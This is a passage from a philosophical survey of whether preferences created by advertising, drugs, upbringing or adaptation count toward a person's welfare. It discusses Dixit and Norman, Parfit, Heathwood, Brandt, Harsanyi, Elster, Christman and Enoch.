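The rule has a stranger consequence when people can end up with no preference. A campaign that made every resident indifferent to what happened on the site would frustrate nobody, so under the rule it would be better than either project, even if the council then let the site become overgrown. The same problem arises for a man who gets great joy from music but longs to hear one lost symphony that nobody will ever find. A drug could painlessly remove his interest in music, along with any wish to keep it. If only frustration matters and abandoned desires don't count, the drug would be an improvement because it would remove a frustrated desire, but most people would think he had lost something wonderful.

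### Judging advertising by the tastes before and after it

Economists met the same problem when they asked whether there is too much advertising. They usually measure a product's worth to customers by how much customers would be willing to pay for it. If an advertisement changes that amount, economists have to decide whether to use the figure from before the advertisement or after it. Dorothea Braithwaite used the earlier figure in 1928. By that standard, persuaded customers buy extra units that are worth less to them than the price, and advertising makes customers worse off unless it also lowers prices.

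In *Advertising and Welfare*, Dixit and Norman (1978) judged advertising by people's tastes both before and after it. They concluded that companies advertise too much even by the later tastes and with the companies' extra profits included in the total. This is surprising because one would expect the later tastes to favour the advertiser.

In an invented example of the argument, a company is the only seller of a shampoo. It sells 1,000 bottles a week for $5 each, and each bottle costs $3.10 to make. It spends an extra $50 a week on advertising, which allows it to raise the price to $5.10 and sell five more bottles. The higher price brings in an extra $100 from the original thousand bottles, and the five new bottles bring in $10 more than they cost to make. After paying for the advertising, the company is $60 a week better off.

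But the $100 came from customers who were going to buy shampoo anyway. The company gained it and the customers lost it, so it adds nothing to the total. If we subtract it from the company's $60, the advertising has made everyone together about $40 worse off.

The choice between earlier and later tastes here affects only the value of the five extra bottles, which were worth a little less than people paid by the earlier tastes and a little more by the later ones. For a small campaign, this difference is tiny next to the $100 customers lose through the higher price, so the overall loss is about $40 by either standard. Dixit and Norman showed in general that if a little extra advertising raises the price, society gains less than the company does, and the difference is the price rise multiplied by the number of units people already bought. A monopolist that advertises until adding more is no longer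 profitable therefore advertises too much. Cutting back slightly would cost the company almost nothing and would lower the price for everyone else.

Bagwell's survey *The Economic Analysis of Advertising* (2003) describes two main objections, one of which is that the argument assumes advertising raises prices. The evidence on this is mixed. For instance, advertising that tells customers about a cheaper shop may force other shops to lower their prices.

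The other objection is that Dixit and Norman left out a possible gain. They used the same tastes to judge the situation before and after the advertising, so if the advertising makes existing customers like their shampoo more, that doesn't count as a gain. If each of the thousand bottles is now worth 20 cents more to the person who buys it, the extra value is $200, which turns the loss of $40 into a gain of $160.

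Whether the $200 belongs in the total depends on what the advertising did. If it told people about a product they hadn't heard of, their gain is surely real. Franklin Fisher and John McGowan pointed out that customers may also value the prestige of an advertised brand, which an unknown one can't provide. In that case people have the same tastes as before and the company is giving them something extra. But if the advertising just made people fonder of the same shampoo, counting the $200 means measuring their earlier satisfaction by their earlier tastes and their later satisfaction by their later ones. That assumes the proactive view, on which creating a stronger desire and satisfying it is a benefit. So economists who want to count the $200 then need a philosophical argument as well as an economic one.

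Carl Shapiro (1980), in a comment also titled *Advertising and Welfare*, found a further problem that arises when there is more than one customer. Dixit and Norman assumed that the people who had the product before the advertising were the ones who would value it most afterwards. Suppose a man buys the last bottle of shampoo in the shop out of habit, while a woman who would love it if she saw the advertisement walks past. The advertisement may lead her to outbid him. Judged by their tastes after the advertising, this is an improvement, but Dixit and Norman's calculation leaves it out.

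Judging a policy by both old and new tastes is still useful when they lead to the same conclusion, because then nobody has to choose between them. Steedman's *Advertising, Welfare Economics and Ethics* describes a simple model in which this happens. To illustrate, suppose an apple grower has 100 apples and a baker has 100 loaves. Without any promotion, they swap 50 apples for 50 loaves. Now suppose the grower uses up four apples on promotion, which makes the baker so keen on apples that he gives 60 loaves for 44 of them. The grower ends up with 52 apples and 60 loaves, more of both than before, while the baker has 44 apples and 40 loaves, less of both. The baker is worse off by his old tastes, his new ones or any others on which more food is better than less.

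Steedman acknowledges that the two rankings may disagree in other cases, and that standard welfare economics then has no way to choose between them. He thinks economists would also have to ask how people came to have their preferences, which their usual methods were never designed to do.

### A drug that creates a desire every morning

The problem in the town and shampoo examples also arises for one person, so it doesn't depend on adding up different people's interests. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit offers to make his reader's life go better by injecting her with an addictive drug. She will wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection, which she can satisfy at once because he will give her plenty of the drug. He thinks few people would accept.

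Parfit used this case against theories that measure how well a life goes by adding up its satisfied desires and subtracting its frustrated ones. Suppose the addict's daily injection satisfies a desire of strength 10, while her wish not to be addicted, which has strength 4, goes unsatisfied. She gains 6 points a day, or more than 80,000 over 40 years. If the rest of her life stays the same, these theories imply that she should be grateful.

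One reply is to count only desires that a person wants to have. The addict would rather not have her craving, so on this view satisfying it does her no good. Heathwood objects that this excludes too much. Some people never stop to consider their own desires, and many animals can't, yet a dog that wants a walk surely benefits from getting one.

Parfit concluded that a desire theory should look only at what people want for their lives as a whole, or for large parts of them. Someone comparing a life with the drug to a life without it would choose the life without it, and her cravings each morning wouldn't count. But not everyone has desires about their whole life. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer also question why such desires should always prevail. A man may want his whole life to be one of stern self-denial even though he is miserable nearly every day.

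A better answer may be that the addict doesn't want the drug in the relevant sense. Heathwood's *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?* (2019) distinguishes being disposed to try to get something from being genuinely attracted to it. Parfit's addict injects the drug every morning, but nothing in his description suggests that the injection appeals to her. If only genuine attraction counts, satisfying her craving doesn't make her life better. This explains what is so bleak about her case, and it is similar to what Smithies and Weiss said about the man who turns on radios.

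In a harder version of Parfit's example, the drug makes the woman adore her morning injection, as other people adore their first cup of coffee. She looks forward to it, enjoys it and is glad Parfit gave her the drug. A theory that counts genuine attraction implies that her life is better in this respect. Some readers will accept that, since the pleasure of coffee seems to improve people's lives in the same way. Others will still feel that Parfit hasn't benefited her by giving her a desire and then satisfying it.

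Someone who feels this way could adopt the reactive view and say that a new desire is no benefit even if it is satisfied. Dietz considers several versions of this view and argues that all of them have significant drawbacks. One difficulty is deciding which desires count as existing. If we count only the desires people have now, the desires a newborn will have at twenty don't matter yet. If we count only the desires people will have whatever we do, suppose Parfit gives the first injection and then throws away the supplies. His victim's craving exists only because of his choice, so her misery at being unable to satisfy it wouldn't count against him. We could say that created desires count when they are frustrated but not when they are satisfied. That deals with the case where the supplies are thrown away, but it brings back Fehige's problem of the man who was better off without music.

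### Swapping difficult desires for easy ones

The drug adds a desire to an otherwise unchanged life. Arneson, who wrote about the planner choosing children's desires, also described a pill that would replace an adult's desires. He imagined that he was married to Sam, committed to his family and friends, and devoted to philosophy and mountain biking. The pill would remove these desires and make him want only casual sex, sectarian sermons, mindless work and television, all of which are much easier to get.

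In *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments*, St. Jules adapts the case so that nobody can blame the result on the poor quality of the new desires. The pill now makes Arneson want only to learn about the world. He leaves Sam, his friends and his career, lives on his savings and reads about science all day. He has no false beliefs about what he has done. By assumption, he would have been happy without the pill, but with it he is even happier and satisfies more of his desires over his whole life.

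If more satisfaction is always better for a person, Arneson would be better off taking the pill. A utilitarian may also have to say that we should give it to him against his will, if it has no bad effects on anyone else. His wish to stay with Sam counts against this, but a large enough gain later will outweigh it. John Rawls complained that such a view treats people as "bare persons", willing to give up any attachment or loyalty for a life with more overall satisfaction.

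One utilitarian reply is that people are often wrong about what is good for them. A man who refuses to move to another city, for example, may later be very glad that his wife insisted. St. Jules answers that this case differs from Arneson's choice about the pill. Someone who underestimates how lonely he will be at sixty is neglecting feelings he is going to have. If Arneson refuses the pill, he will never have the desires it would have produced, so he hasn't neglected anybody's feelings.

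The reply is strong, but it leaves out something Arneson might care about. Suppose the pill would relieve a lifelong misery instead of improving a happy life. The contented man it would produce won't exist if the patient refuses, yet his contentment seems a good reason to take it. St. Jules could explain this by pointing to the misery, which the patient will certainly have if he refuses. That may be the whole explanation, but then someone with a tolerable life would have no reason to take a pill that made it wonderful by changing what he wanted, unless he already wished to change.

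Utilitarians can also point out that forcing pills on people would destroy trust, and that in practice nobody could be sure such a pill would work. St. Jules grants that these are good reasons not to force Arneson but doubts that they fully explain the case. They concern the general effects of forcing pills on people, while the objection was that losing Sam is bad for Arneson, however much he enjoys reading about volcanoes.

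One compromise is that replacing someone's desires is good for him only if it makes him much more satisfied. This would protect Arneson from having his desires replaced for a small gain. St. Jules finds the compromise too permissive, because it still allows us to impose a new outlook on someone if the gain is large enough. A company that could make people's desires easy enough to satisfy would meet any threshold.

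### Does an advertiser benefit people by making them want things?

Advertising rarely changes a person's whole outlook, and the products it promotes are usually less grim than Parfit's drug. *The Problem of Defective Desires* (Heathwood 2005) describes a sleepless viewer who sees a late-night infomercial and wants a Flowbee, a haircutting device that uses a vacuum cleaner, more than anything else. Critics of the desire theory say that satisfying this kind of desire doesn't benefit him. Heathwood thinks they are partly right about the viewer but wrong to reject the theory.

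Often the viewer will lose interest in the Flowbee as soon as it arrives. On Heathwood's version of the theory, he then gains nothing, because a desire is satisfied only while a person both has the thing and still wants it. In other cases he still wants it but has spent the rent money on it. Satisfying the desire is then good for him in itself but bad for him overall, because he can no longer satisfy his desires to eat properly and keep his flat.

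A critic might say that the viewer doesn't *really* want a Flowbee, because the desire isn't his own. Heathwood thinks this can only mean that the desire conflicts with many of the viewer's other desires. If it does, satisfying it may again make him worse off overall, so the theory already covers the case.

The remaining case is the viewer who is pleased when the Flowbee arrives, can afford it, and happily cuts his hair with it for years without regret. The theory implies that the Flowbee has made him better off, and Heathwood thinks that is correct, because a desire's objectionable origin is "not on its own enough to make the desire itself defective". If we denied that the man gains anything, we would be overruling him about his own life because we disapprove of the infomercial that produced his desire.

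This is convincing about the satisfied owner. But Heathwood set Parfit's drug aside in that paper, and a critic could press the comparison. If the infomercial created the desire for the Flowbee as the drug creates the desire for the injection, the owner would be delighted for the same reason as the happy addict. Heathwood could accept both cases, or he could say that the haircuts are useful anyway, but that would be a different defence.

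Even if Heathwood is right about the owner, he hasn't shown that the company was right to make the owner want the Flowbee. He acknowledges that theories of welfare on their own imply nothing about what we morally ought to do. His theory implies that a terrorist who longs to see children suffer is doing well when they do. Heathwood accepts this, and says the case outrages us partly because such a horrible person is doing so well. He also suggests that other people's reason to bring something about comes from its being good overall, which may depend on whether people deserve their welfare and where that welfare comes from. So the satisfied owner may be better off even if the infomercial lied to him or left thousands of other viewers in debt.

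A defender of the company could add the utilitarian premise that an act is right if it produces the greatest total welfare. They could then argue that the infomercial gave people a desire, the Flowbee satisfied it, and they are better off than if they had never had the desire. The circularity argument doesn't refute this defence, because the company no longer claims that people needed a Flowbee before they saw one. The defence now depends on the assumption that people benefit from acquiring a desire that is then satisfied.

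Someone who holds the reactive view will reject that assumption but can still agree with Heathwood about the day the parcel arrives. By then the viewer wants a Flowbee, so the company has a reason to deliver it, but that desire gave the company no reason to broadcast the infomercial.

A defender who assumes that satisfied desires are good wherever they come from has to apply that assumption consistently, comparing the desire for a Flowbee with all the other desires the company could have created that night. The company might have made its viewers just as delighted with the scissors they already had. They would have been equally satisfied with their haircuts without having to pay for a Flowbee.

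## Would it help to count what people would want if well informed?

Suppose the infomercial claimed that a Flowbee cuts hair as well as a barber does, when in fact it leaves tufts. A viewer who believed this may want a Flowbee very much, but it seems odd to say that the company does him good by selling him one. The usual fix is to count people's *idealised preferences*, meaning what they would prefer if fully informed and reasoning well, rather than their actual ones. Since an informed viewer wouldn't want a Flowbee, the company could no longer cite his desire.

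In an example from Heathwood that involves no advertiser, a man badly wants a slice of cherry pie but doesn't know that he has developed a severe allergy to cherries. If he knew what the pie would do to him, he probably wouldn't want it. Information can also add desires. In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) imagines someone who has no wish to eat pineapple but would love it if he tried it. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick suggested that a desire theory should be based on what a person would want if he had "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual", of getting it. In *Well-Being as the Object of Moral Consideration*, Sobel (1998) described such theories as dominant in philosophy.

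Counting what people would want if they were well informed removes much of what a company could gain by lying. It is less clear how much this helps when a company creates a want without lying.

### Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy

The American philosopher Richard Brandt developed a detailed version of the test in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). He wanted to replace the word "good" with "rationally desired", so he needed a way to identify rational desires without relying on anyone's opinion about what is worth having. In his procedure, which he called *cognitive psychotherapy*, a person repeatedly brings the relevant information to mind, as vividly as possible and at an appropriate time. A desire is rational if it would survive this procedure or be produced by it, and irrational otherwise.

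Brandt asked for repetition because he thought people acquire many desires and aversions by conditioning. A woman bitten by a dog at four may know that her neighbour's spaniel is harmless and still dread it. Reading one article about spaniels won't help much, but her dread may fade if she pictures the harmless spaniel whenever she feels afraid. *Brandt's Instrumentalism* describes the therapy as an attempt to change such childhood associations, partly by training people to notice differences they had overlooked.

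Under Brandt's proposal, only facts and logic may change a person's desires. As Sennett explains in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, Brandt ruled out anyone's prestige, evaluative language, rewards and punishments, and artificially induced feelings such as relaxation. A therapist may tell a smoker what smoking does to her lungs, but he may not call it a filthy habit or pay her to stop.

Parents and teachers use praise, prestige and rewards to pass on their values, and Brandt thought this often goes wrong. One of his four types of mistaken desire is the kind that a culture arouses artificially, meaning that experience of the thing itself could not have produced it. For example, a boy may dread marrying outside his religion because his relatives scowled whenever anyone mentioned it. He has no experience of such marriages, and if he thought vividly and often about real ones, he might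 stop dreading them.

Brandt did not reject a desire just because someone had implanted it. Its origin is a reason to suspect that it doesn't fit its object, but whether it is irrational depends on whether it would survive confrontation with the facts. He admitted that some desires may survive because people learned them so firmly when they were young, and he accepted the result: "By my definition these qualify as rational." He meant only that such desires are not irrational, not that someone who lacked them would be making a mistake.

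### Harsanyi's manifest and true preferences

Harsanyi held that people's own preferences are the final test of what is good for them, but he also thought it absurd that we should have the same duty to satisfy their utterly unreasonable wants as their reasonable ones. In his chapter of Sen and Williams's collection *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982), he reconciled these claims by distinguishing two kinds of preference. Someone's *manifest* preferences are those his behaviour shows, including any that rest on false beliefs, careless reasoning or strong passing emotions. His *true* preferences are those he would have if he knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in the best state of mind for making a rational choice. Harsanyi thought utilitarians should count only true preferences.

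In a later paper, *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, Harsanyi described a man with pneumonia who asks for an ineffective drug because he wrongly believes it is the best treatment. A doctor who recommends the effective drug overrules his request, but on the basis of what he would prefer if he knew the medical facts. To defend an unpopular policy in this way, an official would have to show that the people affected would want it if they were informed, not just say that she knows best.

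Harsanyi did not think every well-informed preference should count. He excluded sadism, envy, resentment and malice from the social total, even when they are among someone's true preferences. But he excluded them because of what they are preferences for, so his reason applies equally to a sadist who was born cruel and one who was made cruel by his schoolteachers.

### A daughter who wants to be a barrister

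Suppose Clara's parents want her to become a barrister. They beam and tell the whole family when she plays at being a judge, but change the subject when she helps the carpenter next door. They also tell her, falsely, that carpenters are usually out of work and that most of them wish they had studied harder. At eighteen Clara would much rather be a barrister than a carpenter. She once wanted this just to please her parents, but now the thought of being a barrister appeals to her for its own sake.

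We can apply Brandt's test to Clara's preference. She learns that the local carpenters have a year's waiting list and mostly like their work. She also learns that barristers spend many more evenings reading documents than making speeches. She pictures both lives repeatedly and in detail.

She had ranked carpentry low partly because she wanted a secure income and thought carpenters didn't have one. Once she learns that they do, she still wants a secure income but no longer has this reason to avoid carpentry.

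The appeal that her parents' praise gave to the law is harder to remove, because it isn't a belief that facts can contradict. It may still weaken if Clara often imagines herself at her desk at midnight with nobody admiring her, and then that part of her desire was irrational by Brandt's definition. But it may also survive. Her parents taught her to enjoy being admired for this particular job, and an accurate picture of the job includes a good deal of admiration, because many people do admire barristers.

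Harsanyi described how people can come to want something for its own sake after first wanting it as a means to something else. He thought this often enriches their lives, as when an engineering student who needs mathematics for his calculations becomes fascinated by it. But he warned that status seeking and money making can also take over people's lives in this way, contrary to what they would prefer if informed. This may be true of Clara, but we can't assume it. If she would still choose the bar after learning all the facts and thinking carefully, Harsanyi has to say that the bar is her true preference.

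His own account of motivation explains how that could happen. He thought that preferences depend heavily on factual assumptions, but that once those are settled, people's psychological drives determine what they want. Some drives are innate, and people acquire others through experience and social influence. Clara's parents helped form her drives, so they influenced her true preferences as well as her manifest ones.

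Clara could also learn how her parents went about it. She might be so angry that she loses all interest in the law, or she might laugh and apply to law school anyway. What her parents did matters to the test only through its effect on what she now wants. If they had beamed at her woodwork instead, she might have been equally well informed and preferred carpentry. The symmetry argument therefore applies to idealised preferences too. If either upbringing would have produced a preference she would keep when well informed, the fact that she would keep it is no reason to have raised her for one career rather than the other.

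### Surviving the facts

Sennett thinks Brandt was too ready to accept desires that resist information. An alcoholic who has lost his family, job and friends may know exactly what drink has done to him. If he still craves it when he knows all the facts, his craving is rational by Brandt's definition, although it seems a clear example of an irrational desire.

Harsanyi can deal with this case better. He discussed a drug addict who decides, after thinking carefully about the facts, that he would be better off if he quit. The addict seeks medical help but can seldom resist the drug. Harsanyi took his real preference to be the one he reaches on reflection, however strong his urges are. The same answer works for the alcoholic if he wants to stop drinking. It doesn't work for Clara, because her parents shaped both her desire and her considered judgement, and the two don't conflict.

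Sennett suggests dividing desires into three groups instead of two. Desires that the therapy would change are irrational, those it would create or strengthen are rational, and those it would not affect are neither. This gives a more plausible account of Clara. If she learns how barristers construct an argument and likes the job more as a result, the facts give her desire some support. If she feels exactly as she did at eight, her desire has survived the facts but gained no support from them. But a liking for pistachio ice cream would probably also be neutral, and a preference utilitarian surely wants to count that. So the division separates desires that the facts support from those that merely survive, but it doesn't tell us which surviving desires to ignore.

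Conversely, information can destroy a desire that had nothing wrong with it. Bees pass nectar from mouth to mouth as they make honey. A man who loves honey might never eat it again if he pictured this vividly at every breakfast, though his honey would be as sweet and harmless as before. According to Brandt's test, his love of honey was irrational.

Brandt could reply that only relevant facts count and that this one is irrelevant. But if any fact that would change a desire is relevant to it, this one is relevant. If a fact is relevant only when it affects how good honey is, Brandt needs a prior notion of what is good, which is what he was trying to replace. Loeb (1995) argues that all theories of this type face a problem because they are about what information would cause people to want. People trust informed desires because they assume that knowledge improves desires, but a change caused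 by information need not be an improvement. *Brandt's Instrumentalism* contains a similar complaint, that Brandt confused conditioning with reasoning. On that view, his therapy might distinguish healthy desires from unhealthy ones, but not rational desires from irrational ones.

What someone would want if well informed may not benefit him now. The philosopher James Griffin pointed out that he might love caviar if he fully appreciated it, but that giving it to him before he had trained his palate would not benefit him. Many philosophers respond by asking what his informed self would want for his actual self. Railton's version, which Rosati (1995) quotes, concerns what a person would want himself to want if he were fully and vividly informed and made no mistakes in reasoning. The informed Griffin might love caviar but still recommend toast for his actual self. Heathwood notes that an informed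 self might instead find his actual self pathetic and wish him ill. We could avoid this by stipulating that the informed self wants only what is good for the actual self, but then our definition of a person's good would be circular.

### Why should an informed self have authority?

In *Why idealize?*, Enoch (2005) asked why desire theorists are entitled to improve people's desires. A woman who wants to know the time has good reason to put a fresh battery in her watch, because the time doesn't depend on her watch and a flat battery could make the watch wrong. But if her watch determined the time, every reading would be correct and she would have no such reason to change the battery. Desire theorists believe that people's desires make things good for them and don't merely detect what is good. So if they say that information brings desires closer to what is really good, they have given up their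 theory.

They could say instead that idealising gives more plausible results, which is why most people find it appealing in the case of the cherry pie. Enoch replied that a theory needs further support, because many theories could produce the same plausible results. David Lewis had offered another justification, that people ordinarily trust a desire more when they have a vivid and accurate idea of what they want. Enoch thought this practice makes sense because people ordinarily assume that some things are valuable independently of their desires. He conceded that a philosopher who openly proposes to revise ordinary thinking about value is in a better position to idealise. Sobel observes that this is a large concession, because Brandt and several other leading idealisers had presented their theories as revisions.

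Sobel also offers his own justification, which he illustrates with a test to find out which ice cream someone likes best. The tester might have her cleanse her palate between flavours, make sure she is equally hungry each time, and vary the order in case she can still taste her toothpaste. These precautions are meant to establish how each flavour tastes to her, and the tester can take them without having any view about which flavour is good or which she ought to prefer.

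Sobel argues that a desire theorist likewise idealises so that people know what they are choosing. Someone who wants a thing only because she is mistaken about it doesn't, in one sense, want that thing as it really is. At eighteen, Clara may want to be the kind of barrister she has seen on television. If her good depends on what she wants, we can reasonably ask whether she wants the job that actually exists, without assuming that either career is better.

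Enoch was not persuaded and responded in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, but Sobel's justification seems sound as far as it goes. A separate difficulty, which Sobel had raised in earlier work, is that no one may be able to forecast every option perfectly. Someone who has experienced many possible first kisses can no longer experience one as a person who has never kissed anybody. Clara would have a similar problem if she tried to learn exactly what forty years at the bar are like for someone who has never been a carpenter, and also what forty years of carpentry are like for someone who has never been a barrister.

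Sobel's justification also suggests why idealising does so little about the origin of a preference. The justification gives us a reason to correct Clara's mistakes about being a barrister, but how she came to want the job is not usually part of what the job is like. Similarly, a girl whose parents bought her pistachio ice cream every Sunday may choose pistachio in a flawless tasting. The tester has then found out what he wanted to know, though her parents may be the reason she likes it.

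### Should desire theorists idealise at all?

Murphy (1999), in *The Simple Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, defended the simple view that people are better off when they get what they actually desire. He noted a remarkable consensus among desire theorists that a person's good depends instead on what she would want with better information, though they disagreed about how much she needs. Sidgwick required a perfect forecast, for instance, and Brandt only established facts. Murphy argued that desire theorists should not have started idealising desires in this way.

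Murphy examined two reasons for abandoning the simple view. One is that satisfying a desire based on a false belief seems to do a person no good. He thought the simple view could handle such desires in a principled way without appealing to what anyone would want if informed. Williams's man with the bottle of petrol shows how this might work. The man wants gin, so drinking the petrol doesn't satisfy his desire. The other reason concerns desires that people lack only because they don't know something, such as a desire for pineapple. A defender of the simple view could say that a man who has never tried pineapple already wants to eat things he enjoys, and that pineapple would satisfy that desire.

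Murphy also denied that we should discount a desire merely because a false belief caused it. Suppose Clara first became interested in the law because of her parents' lies about carpenters, but now loves it for itself. On the simple view, becoming a barrister benefits her as much as it would if her parents had been honest. Heathwood, who also counts actual desires, would presumably agree.

This is plausible as a claim about Clara's welfare. It would be strange to tell a happy barrister of fifty that her career had done her no good because her father lied to her about carpenters when she was nine. But it doesn't show that her father was right to lie, or that he can now cite her love of the law as the need he was meeting. The simple view also lets a company count wants that its customers would lose if they learned the truth, provided that it satisfies them. There is still a good case for ignoring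 those wants when we are judging what a company may say in its own defence, rather than how well its customers' lives are going.

### Error and origin

In the town with the vacant site, better information could undo only part of the racetrack campaign's effect. Suppose 400 of the campaign's 650 converts changed their minds only because it falsely claimed that nobody would hear the races from the town centre. The other 250 believed nothing false. The posters of galloping horses gave them a taste for racing, which they would keep even if they knew everything about the track, the park and the campaign.

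If the council counts only what residents would want if well informed, the 400 go back to preferring the park, and support for the track falls from 950 to 550 of the 1,000 residents. The track's backers lose all the support they gained by deception, but they keep a majority because of the 250 people whose taste for racing they created. Without the campaign, the park would have kept its original majority among well-informed residents, assuming full information would not have changed anyone's original preference.

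Counting only informed preferences therefore deals with the objection that an induced preference rests on error, but not with the objection that the policy's backers produced it. It does exclude some preferences because of their origin, since some people would stop wanting a thing if they learned who had made them want it. The circularity argument still applies to the 250, whose informed preference for the track would not exist without the campaign.

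Even if the council knew everything about horses, parks and noise, it would still not know whether to use the informed preferences residents have after the campaign or those they would have had without it. Some philosophers respond by adding a condition about how a preference was formed, which would let the council set aside the 250 even though they have made no mistake about racing.

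## Which ways of forming a preference deprive it of authority?

The 250 residents who came to favor racing because of posters of galloping horses are not mistaken about the track. If the council may set their preferences aside, it must be because of how those preferences were formed. But outside influences help form nearly all preferences, so any test based on a preference's history has to separate the influences that deprive it of authority from those that don't.

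### Elster on sour grapes

In the fable, a hungry fox can't reach some ripe grapes and declares that they are sour. In *Sour Grapes*, the Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster (1983) called a preference *adaptive* if a person forms it in response to a restricted set of options. In the title chapter, *Sour grapes* (reissued in 2016), he used the fable to challenge utilitarians, who would see no loss in keeping the grapes from the fox, since he thinks them sour anyway. But the fox thinks them sour only because he is convinced that he can't have them, so it is hard to justify keeping them from him by citing his preferences.

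This resembles the circularity argument, because the exclusion produced the attitude that would excuse it, except that nobody has to have tried to influence the fox.

The philosopher Richard Holton, in his preface to the 2016 edition of Elster's book, calls the fable slightly inaccurate as an illustration. The fox is wrong about the grapes, and tasting one would correct him. But he might instead have stopped wanting them, or come to want not to eat them. Then he would be making no mistake, and asking what he would want if well informed wouldn't help. Holton also sets out two objections that Elster raised against utilitarians. The first is that if people adapt to whatever they get, every policy will satisfy them, so aiming to satisfy their preferences gives no guidance. The second is that it seems the fox would have been better off with the grapes, however well he copes without them.

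Elster objected to only some adjustments of desires to circumstances. A Buddhist who decides to want less, and works at it for years, is doing what Elster called *character planning*. Her efforts serve a further desire, to have wants that fit the world. The fox's desires change through a blind drive that works, in Elster's phrase, "behind his back". Elster added that character planning has limits, and he thought he had been too enthusiastic about it in an earlier book. A disappointed fox may be unable to stop wanting grapes by deciding to, just as an insomniac can't fall asleep by trying to.

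The contrast explains why the Buddhist seems wiser than the fox, but it doesn't settle which preferences should count. A woman may love the smell of cut grass without knowing why, and nobody would discount her preference for a house with a lawn. Conversely, if a master beats any servant who sulks, a servant may deliberately train himself to love obeying. He has planned his character, but the master can hardly cite the result to defend the beatings.

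### When a preference has adapted

Many preferences that look adaptive are ordinary choices among poor options. Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, described a teenager who most wants to be a composer, then a philosopher, then a lawyer. She learns that she lacks the talent to compose and takes up philosophy. Her preference for philosophy over law hasn't changed. Her preferences would be adaptive only if she came to prefer philosophy to music, so that she would choose philosophy even if she could become a great composer.

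People's feelings can also adapt while their preferences stay the same. Enoch cites Railton's report that patients with a permanent colostomy are happier than they expected to be, and happier than patients with a temporary one, but would still rather live without it. A health service therefore couldn't use their happiness to show that they don't mind having a colostomy.

Enoch thought that a truly adaptive preference is often irrational in one respect. If someone pays you to believe that the number of stars is even, the money may make the belief worth having, but it isn't evidence about the stars. Similarly, a teenager who lacks the talent to compose will be less miserable if she stops wanting to and comes to prefer philosophy, but that doesn't make philosophy a better career than music. Enoch denied that this deprives her preference of authority, because she adapted to a fact about her own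 talents. If she gives you her old violin because she now prefers philosophy, you may take it.

### Christman's test

The American philosopher John Christman wanted a test that would leave the judgement to the person who has the desire. Harry Frankfurt had suggested, roughly, that a desire is fully someone's own if she wants to have it and wants it to guide what she does. Others required all her desires and principles to fit together. In *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), Christman objected that brainwashers could give someone a perfectly coherent set of desires, which she might then live by all her life. Examining her present desires would never reveal the brainwashing, so he examined how they had developed.

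Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes Christman's conditions. In plainer words, a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if:

1. she did not resist its development when she paid attention to how it was developing, or would not have resisted had she paid attention;
2. her lack of resistance did not come from influences that inhibit self-reflection;
3. her reflection is at least minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

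This differs from a test of full information. The woman whose water supply contained an additive still loves the radio after she learns what the company did, so her desire passes that test. But if she would have resisted the change had she noticed it happening, she isn't autonomous with respect to that love.

Mele noticed that the third condition covers only a person's reflection on how the desire developed. A man might have formed a desire with a clear head and since lost the ability to think about it sensibly. Christman wrote to Mele that he meant to require some rationality in the present too.

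Christman did not draw up a list of forbidden influences because he thought someone could autonomously want her choices to come about through any process a critic might name. For example, a woman who pays a hypnotist to rid her of a taste for sweets is governing herself, though by unusual means.

### An upbringing that leaves nothing to object with

Christman's test gives the wrong answer if the influence that produced a desire also ensured that the person wouldn't object to it. Enoch describes a young woman in a highly conservative society where women commonly go hungry so that their husbands and sons can eat more than they need. She prefers this arrangement and identifies with the preference completely. Suppose she also knows how she came to have it and is grateful to her mother for teaching her. Enoch thinks her lack of resistance makes her less autonomous, because it shows how deep the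 oppression goes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* lists unconscious accommodation to oppressive conditions among its "hard cases".

Christman saw this danger in a similar test of Robert Young's, under which a desire is autonomous if the person still identifies with it after learning where it came from. He argued that severe enough conditioning could make someone identify with a desire even then. His second condition is meant to exclude such desires, and it succeeds in the case of a girl whose father beat her whenever she asked a question.

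Christman's test works less well for a girl who asks questions freely and answers them with the values she has learned. She reflects as well as anyone, but she has no standard by which to object. Christman could say that teaching her those values inhibited her reflection. But a child who has learned to love fairness won't object to having learned it either, so Christman would need to explain why the girl's upbringing is different. If he can't, both children pass. Enoch notes that Christman, who later revised his account, has accepted that autonomy is compatible with oppression. That position is consistent, but it means accepting that a person's own reflection won't always reveal what others have done to her.

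### Why consent matters

Enoch approached the problem through consent, because consent changes what other people may do. For example, a person who enters a stranger's home is trespassing unless the stranger invited them in. Enoch argued that people have this power because it is good to shape one's own life, and they could not do so if their consent made no difference to how others may treat their bodies or belongings.

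He also thought everyone should be suspicious of consent. A man who cheerfully hands his wallet to an armed robber still owns it. When oppressed people accept their condition, their acceptance may only be a sign of how severe the oppression is.

According to Enoch, people use the word "autonomy" for two values. *Non-alienation* is the value of living by one's own deep commitments, and *sovereignty* is the value of having the last word. Suppose a man is committed to giving up drink but weakens one evening, and his wife pours his whisky down the sink. She promotes his non-alienation, because his evening now fits his commitments better, but she violates his sovereignty, because the decision was his to make.

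### Mill on polygamy

Enoch uses Mill as an example of a liberal who trusted consent too much. In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill condemned Mormon polygamy but denied that the state could forcibly suppress it, because it was "voluntary on the part of the women concerned in it". Enoch thought this conclusion might be right, but he objected that Mill treated the women's consent as settling the matter and didn't ask what had shaped their wills. The omission is surprising because Mill believed that early training could give almost any idea the authority of conscience.

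Enoch acknowledged that Mill can be read more charitably. Mill also remarked that these polygamous marriages were as voluntary as any others, and that women whom society had taught to see marriage as the one thing they needed might well prefer being one of several wives to not being a wife at all. So he may have been criticising his own readers' marriages, or he may have meant that a polygamous marriage could be the best choice available to a woman in that community.

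Even then, according to Enoch, her consent covers less than Mill needed. A woman who consents to being a third wife rather than a spinster hasn't consented to living in a place that offers her nothing else, and the elders can't cite her wedding to defend her lack of options. But an outsider who banned the marriage and changed nothing else would leave her worse off by removing her best option.

### Preferences shaped by injustice

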